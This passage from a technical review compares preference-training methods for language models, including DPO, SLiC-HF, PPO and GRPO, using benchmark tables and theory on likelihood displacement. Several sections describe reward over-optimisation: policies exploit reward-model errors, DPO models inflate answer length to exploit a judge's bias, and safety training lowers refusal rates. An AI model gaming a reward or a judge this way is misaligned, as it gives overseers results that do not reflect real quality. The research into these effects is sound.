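In the second row, raters correctly prefer B to C. The policy can raise B's probability only by lowering A's, so the best response becomes the least likely and average reward falls. More labels in the same proportions would not fix this. RLHF avoids the problem because it weights each response by its reward rather than by how often raters saw it.

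Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO. During training, it adds an adjustable offset $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response in the data, which can absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. Unrestricted offsets could explain all the labels and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would not move the RLHF solution near the starting point. For one prompt, this requires

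$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) = 0$$

In the example, the condition forces A and B to have the same offset and leaves C's free. The one-point difference between A and B must then come from the policy, which gives $t = 0.5$ and the probabilities in the third row. This holds whichever pair is most common in the data, provided all three pairs appear. The resulting policy scores 1.12, slightly below RLHF's 1.15, because the theory is accurate only when a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point.

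The main test used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and chemistry. Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% correctly before training. The researchers trained it either on pairs of right and wrong answers from the benchmark's training split or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.

| Training data | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 46.6% | 47.2% | 52.0% |
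| UltraFeedback | 27.1% | 31.7% | 39.3% |

AuxDPO also ranked chosen responses above rejected ones more often than DPO did with two smaller models, although IPO beat it in at least one of those tests. Its advantage over DPO was clear when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small adapter. This fits the theory, since a model with fewer adjustable parameters can represent fewer rewards. The researchers did not run PPO, so the experiments don't show whether AuxDPO gets close to RLHF on a real language model.

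The theory may also not fully explain the gains with full fine-tuning. A model with billions of trainable parameters may be able to fit every pair in a dataset of tens of thousands, in which case the exact condition would force every offset to zero. For large models, AuxDPO replaces this condition with a penalty on each batch and keeps the offsets from becoming zero. Some of the improvement could come from the offsets making DPO fit individual labels less closely.

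## How do the methods score against each other and against PPO?

DPO usually scores higher than SLiC-HF when both train on the same preference pairs. Carefully tuned PPO usually scores higher than DPO, by a little on conversation tasks and sometimes by a lot on programming tasks.

Quark and Chain of Hindsight are harder to rank. The KTO, SimPO and RSO papers each compare supervised methods on shared data (RSO is a way of choosing training pairs for DPO or SLiC), but none includes either method. In their 2026 experiments, Li, Dong and colleagues compared Quark with DPO. Quark produced more working programs, but unlike DPO, it sampled new responses throughout training.

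### The same pairs, different losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues covered the widest range of model sizes. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion on a mixture of three preference datasets. GPT-4 then compared each model's replies with the replies that serve as targets in supervised fine-tuning. The comparison had four entrants:

- conditional training with a control token for good or bad responses, the closest relative of Quark and Chain of Hindsight
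- the original SLiC loss, without a reference model
- DPO
- an offline version of PPO, which applied the clipped PPO update to the existing responses, with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one.

DPO and offline PPO matched or beat the other two methods at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Only the two largest Llama models, trained with DPO or offline PPO, won at least half of their comparisons. Up to 7 billion parameters, none of the four methods improved much on supervised fine-tuning. Offline PPO did as well as DPO on every model except Llama-30B, which is surprising because offline PPO's rewards only distinguish "chosen" from "rejected". Offline PPO was also sensitive to its settings.

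Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that DPO and offline PPO did better because they compare a response's probability with the reference model's, whereas conditional training and SLiC use raw probabilities. The learning rate is another possible explanation. Every method ran at DPO's default rate, but their paper recommends a rate two to ten times higher for KTO. Conditional training and SLiC might also have done better at rates tuned for them.

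Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately. They trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on the 805 requests in AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. They trained the two base models on existing preference pairs. The two instruction-tuned models each generated five responses per prompt, and a ranking model selected the best and worst as a training pair. The table gives length-corrected win rates in per cent.

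| Starting model | Fine-tuning only | SLiC-HF | KTO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 8.4 | 10.9 | 13.1 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.2 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 17.1 | 24.1 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 26.0 | 26.9 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 44.7 |

DPO led SLiC-HF by 2.7 to 13.4 points. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, DPO led in three of the four settings and lost in the fourth, where it scored 16.3% and SLiC-HF scored 18.9%. The methods barely differed on MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. Meng and colleagues also found that many later variants of DPO did no better than the original once every method had been tuned.

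The ranking of methods may depend on who runs the comparison. KTO trails DPO in all four rows of this table, but its inventors, Ethayarajh and colleagues, found that it equalled or beat DPO in models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. SimPO's lead in the table also comes from its own inventors. Both KTO results may be right, because the tests differ. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a Mistral-based chat model on the UltraFeedback dataset, it solved 53.5% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K with KTO and 40.0% with DPO, hardly more than the 39.0% it solved before preference training.

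### Where the pairs come from

The choice of training responses can matter more than the choice of loss. Liu and colleagues tested this by combining three losses with three sources of response pairs, starting from the same 770-million-parameter model each time. Two of the sources, discussed under SLiC-HF, were existing human comparisons and responses sampled from the fine-tuned model, which a ranking model then labelled.

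RSO is the third. It filters the fine-tuned model's samples so that they resemble samples from the RLHF target:

1. The fine-tuned model writes 64 responses to a prompt, and the ranking model supplies a reward for each.
2. The program accepts each response with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward and $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the responses not yet accepted.
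3. It repeats this until it has eight responses, then pairs them up, and the ranking model labels each pair.

Liu and colleagues set $\beta = 0.5$ for the filter. A response that scores one point below the best then has a 14% chance of acceptance on each pass, and a response two points below has a 2% chance. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the procedure reduces to keeping only the top few samples.

The figures below are win rates in per cent, as judged by PaLM 2-L, against the human-written summary or the dataset's preferred reply.

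| Loss | Summaries: existing | Summaries: sampled | Summaries: filtered | Dialogue: existing | Dialogue: sampled | Dialogue: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.7 | 69.0 | 71.9 | 24.0 | 39.6 | 41.0 |
| SLiC hinge | 60.5 | 67.3 | 69.3 | 15.7 | 30.7 | 32.6 |
| Hinge with a reference model | 66.6 | 68.5 | 70.8 | 22.9 | 36.0 | 38.6 |

DPO's loss beat the plain hinge in every column, by 1.7 to 8.9 points. Adding a reference model to the hinge closed more than half of the gap in each, so most of DPO's advantage here seems to come from the reference model rather than the logistic curve.

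On dialogue, training on sampled pairs instead of existing ones raised scores by about 13 to 16 points, more than any change of loss did. The ranking model contributed to this gain by labelling the sampled pairs. Even fine-tuning on the best sample, with no negative examples, scored 25.0% on dialogue, about the same as DPO on the existing pairs. The gain held for a larger policy with 11 billion parameters, where DPO scored 52.8% on existing dialogue pairs, 66.8% on sampled pairs and 70.3% on filtered ones. On summaries, scores from all three sources were within a point of one another.

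Human raters comparing three DPO models also preferred the one trained on filtered pairs, choosing it 48% of the time for summaries and 31% for dialogue. Of the other two, they preferred the model trained on existing pairs for summaries and the one trained on unfiltered samples for dialogue, as with the hinge loss.

### PPO against DPO on dialogue and code

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO and PPO on both kinds of task. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the model writes new responses, a judge labels them, DPO trains the model on the new pairs, and the cycle repeats.

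The dialogue comparison used Llama-2-7B trained on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, and PPO had a modest lead. GPT-4 rated PPO's reply better than DPO's in 42% of comparisons, worse in 30%, and equal in the rest. PPO also beat iterative DPO, 36% to 28%. When GPT-4 compared each model's replies with the dataset's chosen replies instead, PPO won 57% of the time and both forms of DPO won 55%.

On a second dialogue dataset, which labels helpfulness and safety separately, DPO's score depended on how the researchers prepared the data. Starting from a general instruction-following model, DPO gave safe replies 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning that model on safe responses first raised the figure to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. That last step also lowered DPO's helpfulness score from 2.46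 to −2.86. PPO reached 99.5% safety and a helpfulness score of 1.69 without any of these steps. Iterative DPO matched PPO's safety but was about as unhelpful as the final DPO model.

The programming results were much more lopsided. Versions of Code Llama were tested on two collections of competitive programming problems, APPS and CodeContests. For APPS, the table gives the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved. For CodeContests, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, ran them on the public tests and submitted ten.

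| Problems and model size | Fine-tuning | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory, 7B | 30.0% | not tested | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS, introductory, 13B | 33.7% | not tested | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| APPS, introductory, 34B | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition level, 34B | 3.9% | not tested | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

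After one pass through the CodeContests data, the DPO model produced meaningless fragments of code. It had trained on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, not on its own attempts. On APPS, iterative DPO trained on the model's own programs, labelled by the same tests that supplied PPO's reward, but still scored below plain fine-tuning at every model size. PPO's advantage depended on model size. At 7 billion parameters it did no better than fine-tuning, despite the paper's statement that PPO surpassed the other methods in all cases.

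These programming experiments provide little evidence about learning from human preferences, because PPO had no reward model whose mistakes it could exploit. The reward was 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise.

### How a weak PPO baseline arises

On APPS, Xu and colleagues' first attempt at PPO, with a batch size of 64, solved 18.0% of introductory problems, compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. Three changes to the training procedure, added one after another, raised PPO's score to the 44.4% in the table above.

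The first was advantage normalisation, which subtracts the batch's average from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one response in ten has an advantage of 9 and the others have −1. The average is zero and the standard deviation is 3, so the values become 3 and −0.33. The size of an update no longer depends on the scale of the reward.

The second change was larger batches, which matter most when success is rare. If 4% of programs pass their tests, a batch of 64 contains two or three successes on average, and 7% of batches contain none. A batch eight times as large contains about 20 successes, which gives a steadier estimate of what to reinforce.

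The third change was to update the reference model during training. After each policy update, the training code replaces the reference model's parameters with a weighted average of their old values and the policy's, so the reference model slowly follows the policy. A frozen reference model can keep the policy too close to its starting point on hard tasks. Updating the reference model changes the problem being solved, because the KL penalty no longer measures distance from the original fine-tuned model, as it does in standard DPO.

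| Training | Dialogue reward, 7B | APPS, introductory, 34B | CodeContests, 34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

The CodeContests column here counts a problem as solved if any of 1,000 programs solves it, so it differs from the earlier figures.

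On dialogue, the untuned version of PPO achieved 94% of the full version's gain in reward. A researcher who checked PPO only on dialogue would have had no reason to suspect a problem, even though on programming tasks the same implementation would have lost badly to fine-tuning. Undetected tuning problems could also have weakened the PPO baselines in the Quark and Chain of Hindsight papers.

### Identical data, and what else matters

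In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept more conditions the same for both methods. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with each method on five preference datasets. PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs as DPO, and PPO's prompts came from the same datasets.

Across 11 benchmarks, PPO's average was 0.7 points higher, a small but statistically significant difference. It was ahead by 1.3 points in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, and behind by 2.5 in truthfulness. Scores for factual knowledge and instruction following hardly differed. PPO models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning on math problems, which may explain part of the lead in reasoning.

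The results behind these averages varied a lot by dataset. PPO's lead in safety came entirely from one dataset, votes by users of the Chatbot Arena website. Training on those votes cut Tülu's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On three of the other four datasets, DPO was slightly safer. PPO also lost 8 points of truthfulness on one dataset but gained 2.2 on UltraFeedback, which gave both methods their best overall scores, 62.2 for PPO and 61.0 for DPO.

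The choice of preference data affected scores much more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues used DPO on 14 datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. Larger datasets did not always give better results. Training on HelpSteer, with 9,270 examples, gave a score of 58.0, and training on the helpful-harmless data, with 158,530, gave 58.1. The best results came from AI-written data in which a model had rated each response separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The accuracy of these ratings mattered more than the quality of the responses.

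Better reward models did little to improve PPO's average score in experiments by Ivison and colleagues. When they used a reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, enlarging it from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the gain over the starting model from 5.8 to 10.3 points. But after PPO training, the larger reward model raised the average score only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that increase came from mathematics, where accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%. Training the smaller reward model on more varied data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it scored slightly lower than before.

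Unlabelled prompts helped PPO when they were similar to the test questions. When PPO used questions from GSM8K's training set and the large reward model, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% to 62%. A broader mix of unlabelled mathematics and coding prompts did not improve overall performance.

In a smaller test on Llama 3 8B, the paper's text says that DPO did better than PPO, but its scores show the opposite, with 64.1 for DPO and 64.9 or 65.8 for PPO, depending on the reward model. Adding the broader mix of prompts to that PPO run lowered its score to 58.9, below the fine-tuned model's 61.3. Even in a careful study, then, a poor PPO score can result from the choice of prompts rather than from the method.

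### Comparisons with GRPO in 2026

Recent studies often use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) alongside or instead of PPO. GRPO scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, so it needs no value network.

Newer models and judges have not produced a clear winner on dialogue. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on two preference datasets and used GPT-5.2 to compare the trained models with the fine-tuned starting model. They also scored the helpful-harmless replies with a separate reward model. The UltraFeedback win rates are corrected for length.

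| Method | Helpful-harmless: win rate | Helpful-harmless: reward | UltraFeedback: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 6.56 | 68.7% |
| DPO on fresh samples | 81.7% | 7.55 | 69.3% |
| IPO | 84.5% | 8.54 | 72.4% |
| PPO | 80.9% | 7.84 | 72.8% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 8.15 | 73.3% |

In a comparison by He and colleagues, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, DPO scored above PPO and GRPO on the helpful-harmless data but below them on UltraFeedback. The reward model instead ranked DPO last on the helpful-harmless data. Over three runs, the standard deviation of the win rate was 3.0 points for PPO and 0.5 for DPO. The researchers conclude that neither family of methods has a consistent edge. Their own method, which adds a reinforcement learning term based on DPO's implicit reward, beat everything else they tested.

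The ranking can change with the length of training. In a separate experiment on the helpful-harmless data, He and colleagues tracked win rates as each policy moved away from the reference model. DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at small KL divergences. At larger divergences, DPO's win rate peaked and then fell, even though the model was still getting better at predicting human preferences on unseen pairs. GRPO's win rate kept rising over the range they tested. A comparison that stops both methods early will therefore tend to favour DPO.

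The methods rank more clearly on judging code. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to read two to five programs and pick the only correct one without running any of them. They compared GRPO with DPO on fixed pairs and with filtered fine-tuning on the current model's own correct answers, using the same number of updates for each method. Random guessing would score 32.1%.

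GRPO had the highest average score at every model size, with 44.4% at 1.5 billion parameters, 65.1% at 7 billion and 80.5% at 14 billion. Filtered fine-tuning scored about 12.6 points lower at each size. DPO's gap to GRPO shrank as the models grew, from 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 at 14 billion. DPO therefore scored well below filtered fine-tuning at the smallest size but about six points above it at the largest. The smallest DPO model scored below chance, mainly because only 43% of its answers could be read as a choice.

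The gap disappeared in one comparison, where the wrong programs were nearly right, passing 70% to 90% of their tests. The largest DPO model scored 67.6%, GRPO 66.8% and filtered fine-tuning 65.2%. DPO was also cheaper, at about $7 per training step for the largest model, including the cost of creating the pairs, compared with $13 for filtered fine-tuning and $37 for GRPO.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues ran each experiment with a single random seed and mostly on one model family. Their task was to pick a correct program, while CodeContests requires writing one, so their results don't contradict DPO's collapse there. They show that DPO can work on a task with right and wrong answers, given a large enough model and well-matched pairs.

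### The results side by side

DPO and reinforcement learning perform almost equally well on general conversation, and which one wins depends on the dataset and the judge. PPO also has a small lead on Ivison and colleagues' broad set of benchmarks. The gaps are largest in writing competition programs and in judging code with a small model, both tasks where tests can check the answers. Among the supervised methods, DPO beats SLiC-HF fairly consistently, by margins that range from slight to large.

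| Study | Task | Model size | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Summaries, existing pairs | 770M | PaLM 2-L | DPO 67.7%, SLiC 60.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Dialogue, existing pairs | 770M | PaLM 2-L | DPO 24.0%, SLiC 15.7% |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2024 | Dialogue | 1.4B to 30B | GPT-4 | DPO level with SLiC and conditional training below 13B, ahead from 13B |
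| Meng and colleagues, 2024 | Open-ended requests | 7B to 8B | GPT-4 Turbo | DPO ahead of SLiC-HF by 2.7 to 13.4 points |
| Xu and colleagues, 2024 | Dialogue | 7B | GPT-4 | PPO preferred 42%, DPO 30% |
| Xu and colleagues, 2024 | Competition programming | 34B | Program tests | PPO 22.4%, fine-tuning 15.2%, DPO 0.0% |
| Ivison and colleagues, 2024 | 11 benchmarks | 13B | Each benchmark's own scoring | PPO ahead of DPO by 0.7 points |
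| He and colleagues, 2026 | Dialogue | 7B | GPT-5.2 | DPO 84.3%, GRPO 81.6%, PPO 80.9% |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | Open-ended requests | 7B | GPT-5.2 | GRPO 73.3%, PPO 72.8%, DPO 68.7% |
| Venkatkrishna and colleagues, 2026 | Picking the correct program | 1.5B | Program tests | GRPO ahead of DPO by 23.3 points |
| Venkatkrishna and colleagues, 2026 | Picking the correct program | 14B | Program tests | GRPO ahead of DPO by 6.7 points |

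## What goes wrong when a contrastive loss is trained on fixed data?

DPO and SLiC-HF widen the gap between two responses' probabilities. Many policies have the same gap, including some that generate bad text. Training on a fixed dataset doesn't correct such a policy, because nobody scores its outputs during training.

### Probability on responses nobody rated

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible responses and a single preference pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$. If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, and the reference model gives them equal probability, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which is zero whenever $b = 0$, for any positive $a$.

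| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy with zero DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second policy nearly always gives a response that nobody rated. PPO can't learn this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for a response the reference model never produces.

The example completes a proof that every policy RLHF can produce also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF can't produce some policies that minimise the DPO loss. The second claim depends on the zero in the first row, and a real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.001. With $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF would also make $y_3$ nine times as likely as $y_1$ if the reward model scored $y_3$ just 0.84 points higher, and the single label doesn't rule out that difference in scores.

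So the strict theorem fails for real models, but RLHF and DPO still differ in practice. RLHF goes wrong here only if the reward model overrates $y_3$, and PPO applies a KL penalty whenever the model generates $y_3$. The DPO loss never includes $y_3$, so the probability of $y_3$ depends on how the network's shared parameters happen to change and on when training stops.

In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. DPO raised the probability of one unrated response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some unrated responses too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO from producing them often.

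Changing the shape of the loss doesn't help much. In their study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and the later version of SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. IPO's finite target sets the gap between the two rated responses but doesn't constrain the probabilities of other responses.

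The hinge loss in the original SLiC-HF is also zero for the bad policy in the table, but the fine-tuning term gives some protection. With $y_1$ as the target, that term is lowest when $y_1$ has all the probability. Quark and Chain of Hindsight avoid the problem on prompts they have trained on, because raising the probability of labelled responses takes probability away from other responses.

### Data that don't match the model

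Xu and colleagues tested the effect of a mismatch between the model and its data in a safety experiment. If both answers in a preference pair were safe, the more helpful one counted as chosen; otherwise, the safer one did. The starting model gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. DPO raised this only to 55.4%, or to 71.8% when the model was first fine-tuned on the dataset's safe answers, while PPO reached 99.5% without that step.

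They attribute DPO's weak result to distribution shift, because the starting model's answers differed from those in the pairs. But fine-tuning on safe answers also teaches safety directly, so some of the 16-point gain probably came from that rather than from a better match with the pairs. A second result supports their explanation more directly. When DPO trained on new answers from the fine-tuned model, 86.7% of its answers were safe after one round and 99.7% after two, although those rounds also differed in using labels from a learned reward model.

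### When the chosen response loses probability

The gap between the chosen and rejected responses also widens if both become less likely and the rejected one falls further. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability. It is benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

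Training with DPO can make the chosen response less likely, a problem called displacement, because responses share parameters. If every response had its own adjustable score, a DPO step would always make the chosen response more likely.

The mechanism is easiest to see with one-word answers. The network turns the prompt into an internal state, a list of numbers, and each token has its own vector. A token's score is the inner product of its vector and the state. DPO moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

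Suppose the vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". Training to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state by (−1, 1). This lowers the score of "No" by 1 and the score of "Never" by 3, but raises the score of "Yes" by 3. "No" gains 2 relative to "Never", but "Yes" gains more than either. The two negative words are so similar that subtracting one vector from the other removes most of their shared meaning.

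Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They asked three models whether they agreed with a statement, then trained each with DPO on one prompt and one pair of single-token answers. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, yes |
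| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes, and "Yes" after a space |

The last row is benign despite the largest drop, since the probability went to other spellings of the same answer.

For longer responses, the theory gives a similarity score for each pair. Let $S_c$ and $S_r$ be the sums of the network's internal states along the chosen and rejected responses. The score is

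$$\langle S_c, S_r\rangle - \|S_c\|^2$$

and a higher score predicts a larger fall for the chosen response. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, and the groups' scores put them in exactly the right order. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses became more likely. Edit distance, an earlier measure of how similar two texts are, did not predict the falls.

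### Fewer refusals after training to refuse

The most worrying result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two answers to every unsafe prompt in a set. A judge model labelled which answers were refusals, and refusals counted as better. In more than 70% of cases both answers were refusals, so a second model chose between them.

DPO on these pairs trained each model to prefer one refusal to another, but it also moved probability away from refusals as a whole. The refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on prompts held out from training. Each model had written its own training answers, so data from other models can't be the cause.

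Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term on the chosen response prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusals further, but keeping much more than 15% lowered them again.

### Later explanations of displacement

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a related "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an unlikely response moves probability mainly to the response that was already most probable. If three responses have probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, a small step against the third raises the first one's score ten times as much as the second's, so the second loses probability even though the step did not target it. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly derives that lost probability flows mainly to the next most probable response.

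Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the loss itself. They prove that the DPO loss follows from the RLHF objective, as Rafailov and colleagues showed, but also from a faulty version that applies the KL penalty only to responses in the dataset. In the faulty version, the best policy moves probability to the unrated response with the highest reward, $r_{\max}$, because doing so is free. If no rated response has a higher reward than that, each rated response ends up with

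$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = e^{(r(x,y)-r_{\max})/\beta \,-\, 1}$$

which is at most $1/e$, or 37%. Even the chosen response loses nearly two thirds of its probability. Real training need not end at this policy, since the loss fits the proper objective equally well, but the loss can't distinguish between the two.

The likelihood of a chosen response may also fall unevenly across its tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the fall to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. A regularising term aimed at low-probability tokens kept the chosen responses' likelihood roughly steady under DPO.

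The effect of displacement depends on the task. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO lowered performance on mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct and probability lost by the chosen response is likely to go to a wrong one. On Reddit summaries, however, Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates at first improved as the chosen responses became less likely, so a falling probability is not a reliable sign of failure.

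SLiC-HF has the same problem, since the theory of Razin and colleagues covers any loss based on the difference between two log-probabilities. The damage should be smaller, though, because its hinge loss has no gradient once that difference reaches the margin, and its fine-tuning term counteracts the displacement. Quark and Chain of Hindsight have no negative examples to cause displacement, but harmful text learned after a low label may still appear in what the model writes after a high one.

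### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In ordinary RLHF, a policy can exploit mistakes in the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised a policy against the second model, and tracked how the policy's gold score changed.

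DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR comparisons, using DPO, IPO and the later SLiC, each at seven values of $\beta$. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset at several points during one pass through the data.

Win rates first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. When the policy was only weakly constrained to stay near the reference model, results were best after just a quarter of the data. The smallest models moved furthest, and their win rates declined almost immediately. DPO and SLiC behaved alike, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model and showed little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters.

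The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these results:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the win rate and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, so the win rate peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate more strongly than they support this formula.

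Developers can't tell when the win rate peaks by watching the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs had much relation to the win rate, so deciding when to stop training requires judging actual outputs.

Pipano and colleagues saw a steep decline with a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained it on TL;DR with a small adapter and $\beta = 0.01$, then had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the original model. They also tested their own loss, SquaredPO, which divides each response's $\beta$ by the ratio of its policy probability to its reference probability. If a chosen response becomes half as likely as it was under the reference model, its $\beta$ doubles, which strengthens the pull back toward the reference probability.

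| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. But SquaredPO barely beat the untrained model, so in this test it prevented harm more than it improved the summaries. The settings were standard for DPO and were not tuned for SquaredPO.

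Chain of Hindsight is less prone to this kind of runaway training because its loss is lowest when the model matches the labelled data, though it can still overfit. Quark keeps selecting new samples by score, so it can exploit the scorer just as PPO can.

### Answers that grow longer

Excess length is the easiest form of over-optimisation to measure. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on two datasets in which chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 against 75.7 tokens in the helpful-harmless dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in TL;DR. The trained models' answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the range of the data.

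DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in implicit reward on the model's own answers. The preference for length therefore appeared mainly in text that the dataset didn't cover.

Park and colleagues subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeat the DPO derivation. The loss becomes

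$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r) + \alpha(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big)\Big]$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair's gradient weight starts at 0.27 instead of 0.5 if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and at 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The model then learns more from pairs in which length can't explain the preference.

The penalty kept answers close to their original length without significantly changing overall win rates. Among models with similar answer lengths, the penalised ones had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. The researchers tested only one model size. They used GPT-4 as the judge, and because it favours long answers, the penalised models' results are more impressive.

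These experiments also suggest why DPO's dialogue win rate peaked so early in the original paper. Within the first tenth of a pass through the data, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers and reached its best win rate. The penalised model improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO quickly exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers and then failed to learn subtler preferences.

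Length is only part of the problem, though. When Rafailov and colleagues added the same penalty in later experiments, quality still rose and then fell, and the penalty may have made the decline worse. Smaller models relied more on length, perhaps because it is an easy feature to learn.

Another remedy is to change how the loss counts tokens. SimPO and RePO divide each log-probability by the response's length, and Pipano and colleagues note that SimPO amounts to DPO with a separate, fixed $\beta$ for each length. RRHF, which dates from 2023 like DPO, already combined a length-averaged hinge loss with fine-tuning on the best response (Liu, Fang and colleagues, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead modifies the likelihood inside DPO to reduce the influence of verbosity, and reports better results with answers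 10% to 40% shorter.

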